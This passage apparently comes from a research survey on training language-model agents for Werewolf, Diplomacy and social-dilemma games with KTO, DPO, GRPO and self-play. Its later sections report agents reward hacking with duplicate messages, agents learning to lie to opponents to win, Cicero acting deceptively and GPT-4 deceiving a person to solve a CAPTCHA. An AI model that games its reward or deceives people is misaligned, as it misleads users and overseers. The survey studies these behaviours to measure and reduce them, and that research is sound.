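Copying a game and playing every branch to the end takes more computation as games get longer and include more players. In *Multi-agent KTO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models without preference pairs to play nine-player Werewolf, with three werewolves against six villagers. Each night the werewolves choose a victim. Three villagers have special powers: the Seer learns whether one player is a werewolf each night, the Witch can save one player and poison one player per game, and the Guard protects one player each night. Each day the survivors talk and vote somebody out.

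A player speaks only once in each situation, so nobody finds out how a different speech would have gone. Ye and colleagues therefore used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a label saying whether a single response was good or bad. Let $m = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$ measure how much more likely the policy has made a response than the reference policy did. The losses for good and bad responses are

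$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{good}} = \lambda_D\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(m - z_0))\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{bad}} = \lambda_U\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - m))\big].$$

Here $z_0$ is the policy's average divergence from the reference. KTO trains a good response to gain more probability than this average and a bad response to gain less, whereas DPO trains a good response to gain probability relative to a particular worse one. The constants $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ balance the two kinds of label. The researchers weighted their 12,000 good responses at 0.7 and their 8,000 bad ones at 1, so both groups had about the same total weight.

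KTO also gives less weight than DPO to labels that strongly contradict the policy. When the expression inside $\sigma$ is −4, DPO gives the pair 98% of its maximum weight, while KTO gives the response only 7% of its maximum because its loss is nearly flat at both ends. KTO can therefore ignore some wrong labels, but it may also ignore correct labels in the situations where the policy has most to learn.

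The training had two stages. The models first learned to imitate 17 experienced players, who had recorded 331 games and written down their reasoning. The researchers then ran games among a varied pool of models and used three rules to label the responses.

| Rule | What it judges | Example of a good response | Example of a bad response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristics about roles and tactics | night actions and votes | the Witch poisons a werewolf | the Guard protects a werewolf |
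| The vote after a speech | speeches | a werewolf speaks and survives the vote | the Seer speaks and more than half of the villagers vote against them |
| A check by a language model such as GPT-4o | speeches | the speech agrees with known events | the speech contradicts known events |

The first rule relies on hidden roles, which the program can access but most players cannot. A Guard who protects a convincing werewolf gets a bad label for what may have been a reasonable choice. Luck also affects some labels. On the first night the Seer knows nothing about the other eight players, three of whom are werewolves, so a random check gets a good label 37.5% of the time. But each label depends only on one action and what happened soon afterwards, so luck affects it less than it affects the result of the whole game.

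Ye and colleagues tested this difference by training two versions of a 14-billion-parameter model. One learned from the step-by-step labels. The other learned from labels that the program assigned by marking actions in won games as good and actions in lost games as bad. The two versions then played each other and three other agents. The version trained on step-by-step labels won 54.5% of its games on average, and the version trained on labels from game results won 45.8%. The second version won 47% of its games against the model trained only to imitate experts, so labels from game results probably did not help and may have made the model slightly worse. If each pairing took 100 games, as in the paper's main tournament, chance would typically move a single win rate by about five percentage points, so the averages are more reliable than the win rate from any one pairing.

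Both versions used the same loss, so the experiment compares sources of labels, not KTO with PPO. PPO would have had a value function to help with credit assignment, whereas the game-result labels gave equal credit to everything a winning player did. The step-by-step labels also contain a good deal of human knowledge about Werewolf tactics. Still, the experiment shows that an agent can learn more from a binary label on a single action than from one on a whole game.

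The source of the games had an even larger effect. In a separate test with a model of the same size, the imitation model won 49.9% of its games on average. Training it with KTO on labels from the experts' recorded games reduced this to 37.4%. Labels from games in which the model played only copies of itself gave 48.3%, and labels from the varied pool gave 53.4%. The self-play version had apparently learned to beat players like itself, since it won 62% of its games against the imitation model but only 29% against an agent that used reinforcement learning to choose its actions and a language model to write its speeches.

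The largest version, with 72 billion parameters, also played against experienced people. When it controlled one whole side, it won 12 of 20 games (5 of 10 as the villagers and 7 of 10 as the werewolves). With so few games, its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. In 30 games that mixed people and models, it won 61.8% of the time (±8.3 points), while the people averaged 54%. When people guessed whether each other player was human, they were right about this model only 48.9% of the time.

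Its advantage over other agents was less consistent. It won 53% of its games against the reinforcement-learning agent, too few to establish a clear lead. It beat GPT-4o in 65% of games under the rules used in training, but in only 46% after the researchers replaced the Guard with a new role, the Hunter. Ye and colleagues describe their method as essentially offline and think online reinforcement learning could produce stronger play.

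### A game solver as the labeller

In *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025), a different team from DipLLM's developers, took their preference labels from a game-solving algorithm. They used a smaller version of Werewolf, with two werewolves and five villagers. Their method, Latent Space Policy Optimization (LSPO), has three steps.

An eight-billion-parameter language model first plays 1,000 games against itself. Whenever a player has to speak, the model writes three strategically different statements and uses one at random. A clustering program then groups thousands of statements by similarity into a few types, such as hiding one's role or claiming to be the Seer. Each role has two or three types at first, and one more in each later round.

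The second step solves this simplified game with counterfactual regret minimisation, a method that researchers developed for games with hidden information and have used in poker. For each available action $a$, the solver keeps a running total:

$$R_t(a) = R_{t-1}(a) + u(a, \pi_{-i}) - u(\pi).$$

Here $u(\pi)$ is what the player expects to earn with its current policy, and $u(a, \pi_{-i})$ is what it would earn by choosing $a$ while the others' policies stayed the same. The total measures how much the player regrets not having chosen $a$, so the solver chooses actions with positive totals more often. In the regret that Knox and colleagues used, a high value instead means a poor decision.

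In the last step, the program ranks the three statements from each situation by the regret of their types, and DPO trains the language model on the resulting pairs. The process then repeats with the new model. The paper describes statements with lower regret as preferred, which conflicts with the formula above. Since the agents improved, the labels probably followed the strategies the solver favoured.

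Win rates against the final agent rose steadily over three rounds of training. As werewolves, the models won 54% of games after the first round, 63% after the second and 73% after the third. As villagers, they won 18%, 23% and then 27%. The first model sometimes admitted that it was a werewolf, while later models invented results from the Seer's checks or defended their partners. The final agent did slightly better on each side than the strongest of four other agents. It won 73% of games as werewolves, compared with 69%, and 27% as villagers, compared with 25%. These figures have uncertainties of around ten points, so the comparison between agents is inconclusive.

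DPO's contribution is also unclear. In one test, the researchers kept the solver but removed the fine-tuning, and gave the model examples of the chosen type of statement instead. The win rate rose from 63% without fine-tuning to 70% after one round of it for the werewolves, and from 25% to 30% for the villagers. Fine-tuning may well have helped, but the differences are within the margin of error. The reward also depended on more than winning. Winners received 300 points and losers lost 300, but players also gained points for surviving, and villagers for voting correctly.

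The solver's values summarise many simulated games, so luck affects them less than it affects the result of a single game. The search values behind DipLLM are similar in this respect. But, as in the standoff, labels for single actions don't record the proportions in which the solver mixes its strategies.

### How these designs differ from the Diplomacy test

| | DipLLM's DPO test | GameTalk | Multi-agent KTO | LSPO |
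|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the options share a starting point? | not reported | yes | no pairs needed | yes |
| On-policy data? | not reported | yes | no, a fixed set of games among several models | partly, with new games each round |
| Players | seven, each playing for itself | two | nine, on two sides | seven, on two sides |
| Length | many turns | up to five turns per player | several nights and days | up to three nights and days |
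| Choices in one turn | joint actions for all of a player's units, often more than $10^{21}$ | free text, and a move, a price or an offer | free text, or a choice among players | free text, grouped into two to five types |
| Source of labels | computed rewards | final reward plus shaped rewards | heuristics, later votes and a language model | a game solver |

The number of players alone cannot explain DPO's failure in Diplomacy, since preference labels worked in Werewolf with seven and nine players. But Werewolf has only two sides, and everyone on a side wins or loses together, whereas a Diplomacy player has six separate opponents whose alliances can change.

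The size of the action space does not fully explain these successes either, since there are far more possible speeches than legal orders in Diplomacy. In all the successful designs, each label concerns one response. None of the agents had to order ten units at once, where one bad order can spoil nine good ones. These experiments therefore do not test the claim that preferences over such joint actions are especially ambiguous.

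LSPO is probably the best template for a new experiment in Diplomacy. The agent could write several complete sets of orders for its own units from the same position, and DipLLM's search could estimate the value of each set. This would keep the preference pairs close to the agent's own play and remove much of the luck from the labels. Some pairs would still have nearly equal values, a problem that also affects Conchello Vendrell and colleagues' branches and LSPO's rankings.

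### How close are on-policy DPO and GRPO?

When rewards are binary, as noted earlier, DPO and unclipped GRPO differ only in the weights they give to pairs of won and lost attempts. Suppose a share $p$ of a group's attempts are wins. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows that GRPO's advantages are then

$$A_{\text{win}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{loss}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

In a group with two wins and six losses, each win counts +1.73 and each loss −0.58, so the two sides balance. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients that make a won and a lost attempt more likely. Averaging over the group gives the GRPO update without clipping or a penalty, shown here beside the DPO update:

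$$\text{GRPO:}\;\; \sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\,\mathbb{E}\big[g_w - g_l\big], \qquad \text{DPO:}\;\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\sigma(\beta h))\,(g_w - g_l)\big].$$

As before, $h$ measures how far training has shifted the policy towards the preferred option. GRPO's weight depends on how often the group won. It is 0.5 when the group wins half its attempts and 0.3 when it wins 10% or 90% of them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes GRPO as a contrast between successes and failures, with weights that adapt to the policy's success rate. DPO's weight depends instead on how the policy already ranks each pair.

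The weights affect where training stops. In the earlier example, move A wins 60% of games and move B wins 50%. DPO with a fixed reference policy and $\beta = 0.1$ stops when the agent plays A 98% of the time. GRPO without a penalty continues until the agent always plays A, so the two agents would behave almost identically.

Even this difference disappears if the reference policy is updated during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO with two attempts as approximately a DPO loss whose reference is the policy that produced the attempts. After each update, the measurement of $h$ restarts from zero, and the agent can continue towards A.

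With more than two possible rewards, the size of a win or loss also matters, but GRPO can still favor the worse action. In the earlier example, a raid gains one port nine times out of ten and loses twelve ports otherwise, so holding is better on average. In a group with four raids and four holds, there is a 66% chance that no raid fails, and each raid then has an advantage of +1. If one raid fails, the heavy loss also increases the standard deviation, so the four raids have an average advantage of only −0.27. Across all such groups, a raid's average advantage is about +0.55, so GRPO would train the agent to raid, as DPO would.

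This happens because GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that subtracts the average but omits the division, so its average update would correctly favour holding. In a game such as Diplomacy, where a plan may gain one supply centre or lose several, whether GRPO includes this division could matter more than whether the agent is trained with GRPO or DPO.

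### Does the loss or the data matter more?

Outside games, recent comparisons mostly find that how recently the model generated its training data matters more than the choice of loss. Lanchantin and colleagues found that on-policy DPO and GRPO performed similarly, while offline DPO did much worse. They also changed the loss in several ways, with little effect. Using all pairs of correct and incorrect answers in a group, instead of one random pair, made no substantial difference in mathematics, and neither did adding the GRPO loss to the DPO loss. An imitation term did not help either, probably because the preferred answers had not become much less likely without it.

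The training answers could also come from a somewhat outdated model. On the standard mathematics problems, accuracy was 58.9% when the model that wrote the answers received new weights every 100 updates, and 58.7% when it received them after every update. On open-ended requests, an interval of 10 updates worked well, but 100 made training too unstable. Games could require shorter intervals if the opponents are learning too.

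Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, tested the similarity between the methods from the other direction by reducing GRPO's groups from 16 attempts to two, which makes each group a single comparison. Performance stayed about the same, with one eighth as many attempts and over 70% less training time. This suggests that precise group averages are not the main source of GRPO's strength. In a game that the agent wins 10% of the time, only 18% of pairs would contain both a win and a loss, so most pairs would teach it nothing. But 16 games form eight pairs, and on average more than one of these would be useful.

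Giving methods equal amounts of data for a fair comparison can make them more alike. *Humanline* (2025) tested online DPO, KTO and GRPO with two answers per prompt, so that each method had about the same amount of data. According to the paper, groups of two prevent GRPO from using the size of the rewards, one of its strengths. A close result in such a test would not show that the methods are equally good when rewards vary widely.

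Studies agree less about which tasks need fresh data. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) changed only the source of the answers, keeping the DPO loss the same. Its results support the hypothesis that on-policy data help mainly when answers are objectively right or wrong, as in mathematics, and make little difference in open-ended tasks such as creative writing. A game that ends in a win or loss seems to belong in the first group. But Lanchantin and colleagues found a much larger gain from fresh data on open-ended requests than in mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis, even though the two scales aren't directly comparable.

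Fresh data are also of limited use if only the rejected options are fresh. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) proves that when the preferred answers stay fixed and the current policy supplies the rejected ones, the DPO update is almost the same as imitating the preferred answers, with an added penalty for leaving the reference policy. The quality of the preferred answers limits how good the policy can become. In Diplomacy, pairing DipNet's best recorded orders with the agent's latest mistakes would therefore mostly train the agent to copy DipNet. To become much stronger than DipNet, the agent would need preferred orders from a better source, such as its own most successful plans or a search.

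## What does a reward for winning leave out?

An outcome reward can be correct in every game and still not determine how an agent should play. Policies that earn the same reward when playing with copies of themselves can earn very different rewards with other players. The reward also gives a win by betrayal the same value as a win by keeping promises.

### Winning among copies of oneself

Suppose France and Germany attack a province together in Diplomacy, and one must move while the other supports. "France moves" and "Germany moves" are both equilibria, and agents that train against copies of themselves will settle on one of these conventions, possibly by chance. If they later play with people who use the other convention, the attack fails every time.

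In 2021, Bakhtin and colleagues found strong signs of this problem with DORA, a Diplomacy agent that learned entirely from self-play, without human games or shaped rewards. Its one-turn search resembles piKL-Hedge, the search behind DipLLM's training values, but does not favour human-like play. The search result becomes the training target for two networks, one that estimates the value of positions and one that proposes joint actions. To find good orders missing from the list of candidate actions, DORA changes the orders of a few neighbouring units in a promising action and keeps the best variant if it scores higher.

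In a two-player version of Diplomacy with only France and Austria, DORA beat leading human players, averaging 78% after a correction for luck. With seven players the results were very different. An agent as strong as its opponents would score 14.3% in each of these tests:

| One copy of | Six copies of | Score of the single agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
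| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play agent started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play agent started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot, the search agent by Gray and colleagues, learned from human games. DORA did slightly worse than average among SearchBots, but a lone SearchBot did far worse among DORAs, so DORA was not simply a weak player. The clearest evidence comes from two DORA runs that used the same algorithm and reward but different random seeds. Each agent did badly when it played among copies of the other.

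### Human games as a constraint

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) kept self-play but added a penalty for departing from a policy learned from human games. Its agent, Diplodocus, extends piKL-Hedge by having every player draw its own penalty weight $\lambda$ in each round of the search. A player with a higher $\lambda$ sticks more closely to human habits and gives less weight to reward. Diplodocus plans for opponents with both high and low $\lambda$ but chooses its own orders with a low $\lambda$.

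Suppose people choose a familiar order 90% of the time and an unusual one 10% of the time, and the unusual order is worth 0.05 more. If these values stay fixed, a player with $\lambda = 0.1$ chooses the unusual order 15% of the time, and a player with $\lambda = 0.01$ chooses it 94% of the time. If the orders are worth the same, both players keep the human 90/10 split. In the joint attack by France and Germany, the simulated partner usually follows the human convention, so matching it also earns more reward.

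The researchers tested their agents in a mixed population of Diplomacy programs and then in a tournament with 62 people. Every tournament game had one agent and six people, and each agent played 50 games.

| Agent | Use of human games in training | Score among programs | Score among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | pull towards human play throughout | 28% | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | the same, with a weaker pull for some players | 29% | 26% |
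| BRBot | learned the best reply to a model of human play | 18% | 23% |
| DNVI-NPU | human starting point, and human-like candidate orders during self-play | 20% | not tested |
| DNVI | human starting point only | 15% | not tested |
| DORA | none | 13% | 13% |

The scores among people have standard errors of three or four percentage points, so Diplodocus's lead over DORA is clear but its lead over BRBot is not. The tournament also does not show that Diplodocus plays better than the best people. Three expert players judged the games without knowing which agent was which. Each chose a Diplodocus agent as both the strongest and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

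DNVI's result shows that starting from human play is not enough to keep an agent's play humanlike. Its choices moved away from those of human players during training, whereas Diplodocus-High became much stronger while still predicting human moves well.

Diplodocus uses human data differently from a method trained on preference labels, because the game determines which play is better. The human records set which habits it expects from other players and how far its own play departs from those habits. The records therefore only need to show what people usually do, even if they don't contain the best move, and no labeller has to judge the moves.

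### When each player's reward works against both

In a social dilemma, each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both are selfish than if both cooperate. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues built a game of this kind, Trust-and-Split, in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025). In each round, two players divide ten coins. Each player holds a private rock, paper or scissors card. Each coin is worth 10 to the player whose card wins and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages and then each claim a number of coins. If the claims add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims.

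A fair player claims all the coins with the winning card and none with the losing card. A greedy player always claims all ten. If each player holds the winning card half the time, the average reward per round is:

| | Other player is fair | Other player is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 50 | 25 |
| Greedy | 52.5 | 27.5 |

Playing greedily always adds 2.5 to a player's reward, yet two greedy players earn barely half as much as two fair ones. Piche and colleagues trained language models from several families with GRPO, giving each player its own reward. The models ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players choose to cooperate or defect, every model was more cooperative before training.

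One remedy is to reward both players for their combined earnings. In Trust-and-Split, agents trained this way earned 49.9 with each other, close to the maximum, but only 17.5 against greedy agents, which earned 50.6. This remedy fails in Diplomacy, where the seven players' scores have a fixed total. Two allies can still increase their joint share, and either can then gain by attacking the other.

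Piche and colleagues instead used Advantage Alignment, which changes the advantage in the policy update. If $A^1_t$ is the agent's own advantage on turn $t$ and $A^2_t$ is the other player's, the agent learns from

$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\, A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A^1_k.$$

The sum measures how well the agent has done so far, with more weight on recent turns. $\beta$ sets the strength of the extra term and is unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO. Suppose $\beta = \gamma = 1$, and a generous action has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +3 for the other player. If the agent's earlier advantages add up to +2, the total is $-1 + 3 \times 2 = +5$, and training makes generosity more likely. If they add up to −2, the total is −7, and training makes it less likely. The agent therefore learns to return good treatment and punish bad treatment.

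In Trust-and-Split, these agents earned 41.6 on average with each other. Against greedy agents they earned 26.2 to the greedy agents' 30.0, losing by much less than the unconditional cooperators did. They took some advantage of the unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 to the cooperators' 37.1. Without the extra term, agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma earned 1.0 per round instead of 2.96.

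The remedy is not yet dependable. Two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play, and the method failed in all three runs with a model from another family, where the model's output became malformed. The method also needs the other player's advantages during training, which are available in self-play but not from a human opponent. All the tests had only two players.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents to cooperate using individual rewards alone by changing the training partners. The agents, which were much smaller than language models, played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma per game. Half their games were against other learning agents and half against fixed strategies drawn at random. The agents weren't told which partner they had, so they had to work it out during the game and adapt.

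A partner can extort an adaptive agent by making cooperation the agent's best reply and then keeping most of the benefit. When two agents had both learned to extort, each pushed the other towards cooperation. The agents ended up defecting when there were no partners with fixed strategies, or when they were told who their partner was.

Individual reward does not always produce greed. The range of partners also matters, although adding more partners of a similar kind may not help. Piche and colleagues also included older versions of the agent as opponents, but the agents still became greedy without the Advantage Alignment term.

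### Side effects of a small bonus

Developers often add shaped rewards because wins are rare, and these can create goals of their own. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with GRPO on full Diplomacy, in which players exchange messages. The reward contained no term for winning:

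| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Gaining or losing a supply centre | +1 or −1 |
| Each supply centre above the starting number | +0.2 |
| Sending a message during a movement phase | +0.02 |
| Sending a message during a retreat or adjustment phase | −0.05 |
| Making a malformed request to the game program | −0.1 |

Games lasted ten phases, only a few game years. Each of the 25 training steps used 128 games, in groups of 16. Training had no penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

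Fifty messages earn only as much as capturing one centre, but if all 16 attempts in a group finish with the same centres and no errors, any difference in their rewards comes from the number of messages.

Late in training, the agent began reward hacking by sending duplicate messages, which earned reward although the designers did not want them. It also began writing duplicate entries in its private diary, which earned nothing. Yan and colleagues conclude that a habit learned through reward can spread to similar actions that earn none. Credit assignment may also have contributed, because useless diary entries written alongside the messages would share their advantage. The evidence comes from one run, which is not enough to separate the two explanations.

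To find other changes, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity into features that often match recognisable ideas. They ran the transcripts through a separate model, Gemma 3, and looked for features that became more or less common during training. The agent increasingly adopted an imperial persona with royal titles, issued ultimatums, claimed spheres of influence and corrected its own reasoning. It also produced more corrupted text and made fewer errors in using the game program.

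Some of these descriptions helped people recognise the changes. Without a description, participants who saw one early and one late excerpt identified the later one 48% of the time, no better than guessing. A description of the territorial claims raised this to 100%, and one of the imperial persona raised it to 83%. Accuracy was only 25% with a description suggesting that deception had increased. Each figure rests on a handful of answers, and the excerpts may be too short to reveal a lie that unfolds over several turns. The study therefore provides no good evidence that deception increased, but it does not rule out an increase.

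A change in behaviour during training does not necessarily improve play. Yan and colleagues gave an untrained model ten of the behaviours as advice, with examples, and its average game score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. Each condition had ten games, and the model received all the advice together, so the experiment cannot show which behaviours helped or whether royal titles had any effect.

### Does deception learned in games carry over?

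Diplomacy and Werewolf permit lying, so a reward for winning encourages it whenever it helps an agent win. Agents can learn to lie without being told to, as in GameTalk's price competition. In Trust-and-Split, one agent trained against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model. The agent sometimes told its opponent that scissors beat rock and that the opponent should therefore claim fewer coins, and the larger model accepted this.

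Truthful training data may not prevent deception. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) notes that Cicero's developers trained its dialogue model on a truthful subset of games and wanted it to be largely honest. The paper still says Cicero behaved deceptively, because it was pursuing goals in a game that penalises players for revealing hostile plans.

The best evidence on transfer is about new opponents within games. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on three hidden-role games. The model first imitated turns from won games, then learned with GRPO from wins and losses, with a penalty for unreadable output. The program replayed each starting position eight times, so GRPO compared attempts with the same roles and seating. The model's win rate in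 these games rose from 57% after imitation to 81%, a much clearer gain than Zhang and colleagues obtained from wins and losses in similar games.

Across these three games and three others that the model had not trained on, the gains differed by side:

| Side played by the model | Opponent | Win rate after imitation | Win rate after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, which looks for hidden players | Gemma-3-27B, used in training | 44.4% | 61.1% |
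| Majority | Qwen3.8-27B, new | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Hidden | Gemma-3-27B, used in training | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hidden | Qwen3.8-27B, new | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The model's improvement at finding hidden players carried over to a new opponent, but its improvement at staying hidden did not, probably because it had learned what fooled one particular model. That is mildly reassuring, though training against many opponents might produce more general deception, just as varied partners changed what Weis and colleagues' agents learned.

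There is little direct evidence about deception outside games. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) describes how the language model DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote down lessons from its own games, including elaborate strategies for deceiving others. The paper warns that the same process could be misused to produce deceptive prompts for use elsewhere, but it does not test whether deception learned in the game transfers to other settings.

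A proper test would put the same model in ordinary conversations where it has a reason to hide bad news, both before and after game training. The measurement before training is needed because language models can deceive without game training. *WOLF* (2025), a Werewolf benchmark, cites a case in which GPT-4 pretended to be visually impaired so that a person would solve a CAPTCHA for it.

### Can labels cover what the score omits?

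Suppose an agent gets the same score in two Diplomacy games, but keeps its promises in one and breaks them in the other. The outcome reward is the same for both games, but a labeller can prefer the one in which the agent was honest. Having labellers compare only games with equal scores would also keep strong play from influencing their labels.

Some conduct is easier to label than strategy. If France promises to support a German move, a program can check whether France ordered that support on the same turn without estimating what the move was worth or predicting how the other five players will respond.

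Intentions are harder to judge. *WOLF* collects deception labels for individual statements from both the speaker and the other players. The speaker may know whether it meant to mislead, but an agent trained to deceive might not report this truthfully. The other players see only what it said and did, and could mistake an honest error for a lie.

The main objection is that labels for conduct, like labels for joint actions, depend on other players. If France promises Germany peace and then attacks, the attack may be a betrayal or a response to German armies already moving towards Paris. Keeping a promise to Germany may also mean helping it destroy England, which is cooperative towards one player and hostile towards another. People who agree on the facts may still disagree about whether lying is unfair in a game that allows it.

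One way around this is to define cooperation in advance. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest whose designers chose which strategies counted as cooperative. An agent's score depended on the proportion of players who chose those strategies together. This works in scenarios built around a clear opportunity for mutual gain. In Diplomacy, the designers would have to decide which alliances and betrayals count, and the agent would learn whatever definition they chose.

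A language model could apply more flexible standards, but He and colleagues warn that these judges are expensive and noisy, and that agents can learn to exploit them. This is a reason to use labels first for narrow, checkable conduct such as broken promises, and to be more cautious with broad judgements such as "played fairly".

### Combining the two signals

The simplest combination adds a reward for conduct to the reward from the game. GameTalk did this with its bonus for natural-sounding replies, which worked with both DPO and GRPO.

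It is hard to set the penalty for lying relative to the reward for winning. Suppose a win adds 1 to the agent's reward and each lie subtracts 0.05. The agent then gains nothing from a lie that raises its chance of winning by 3 percentage points, but still gains from one that raises it by 20 points. A fixed penalty therefore removes the minor lies and leaves the ones that matter most. A much larger penalty could stop those too, but it would make any mistake in detecting lies more harmful.

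Another approach uses judgements to adjust the game's signal. STRATAGEM does this for the quality of reasoning, and a similar method could reduce the advantage of a win that depended on a broken promise. If a supply-centre reward favoured treacherous play, the method by Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill for correcting a hand-written reward could in principle use labels to lower the reward for those games. It is still unclear how well that method works when people disagree in their judgements.

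A developer can also train in stages, first teaching acceptable conduct and then training on game results with a penalty for departing from the policy learned in the first stage. Diplodocus shows that such a constraint can preserve human conventions while an agent becomes stronger. But human Diplomacy players lie too, so penalizing departures from ordinary human play would preserve some lying. To encourage honesty, the developer would have to train the first-stage policy on selected games or conduct labels.

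Even an honest reference policy gives limited protection against lying. Suppose the reference policy lies 1% of the time in some situation, and lying raises the expected reward by 0.1. Under the penalised objective used to derive DPO, the best policy lies 2.7% of the time when the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is 0.1, but 60% of the time when $\beta$ is 0.02. A weaker penalty gives the agent more freedom to find strong moves, but also lets it lie more often when lying is profitable.

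None of these experiments combined game results with labels for honesty and then measured playing strength and honesty against unfamiliar opponents. Diplomacy with messages would suit such a test, since every promise and order is on record. Researchers could train one agent on results alone and another on results plus labels for broken promises, then compare their scores and how often each kept a promise when breaking it would have given it an advantage.
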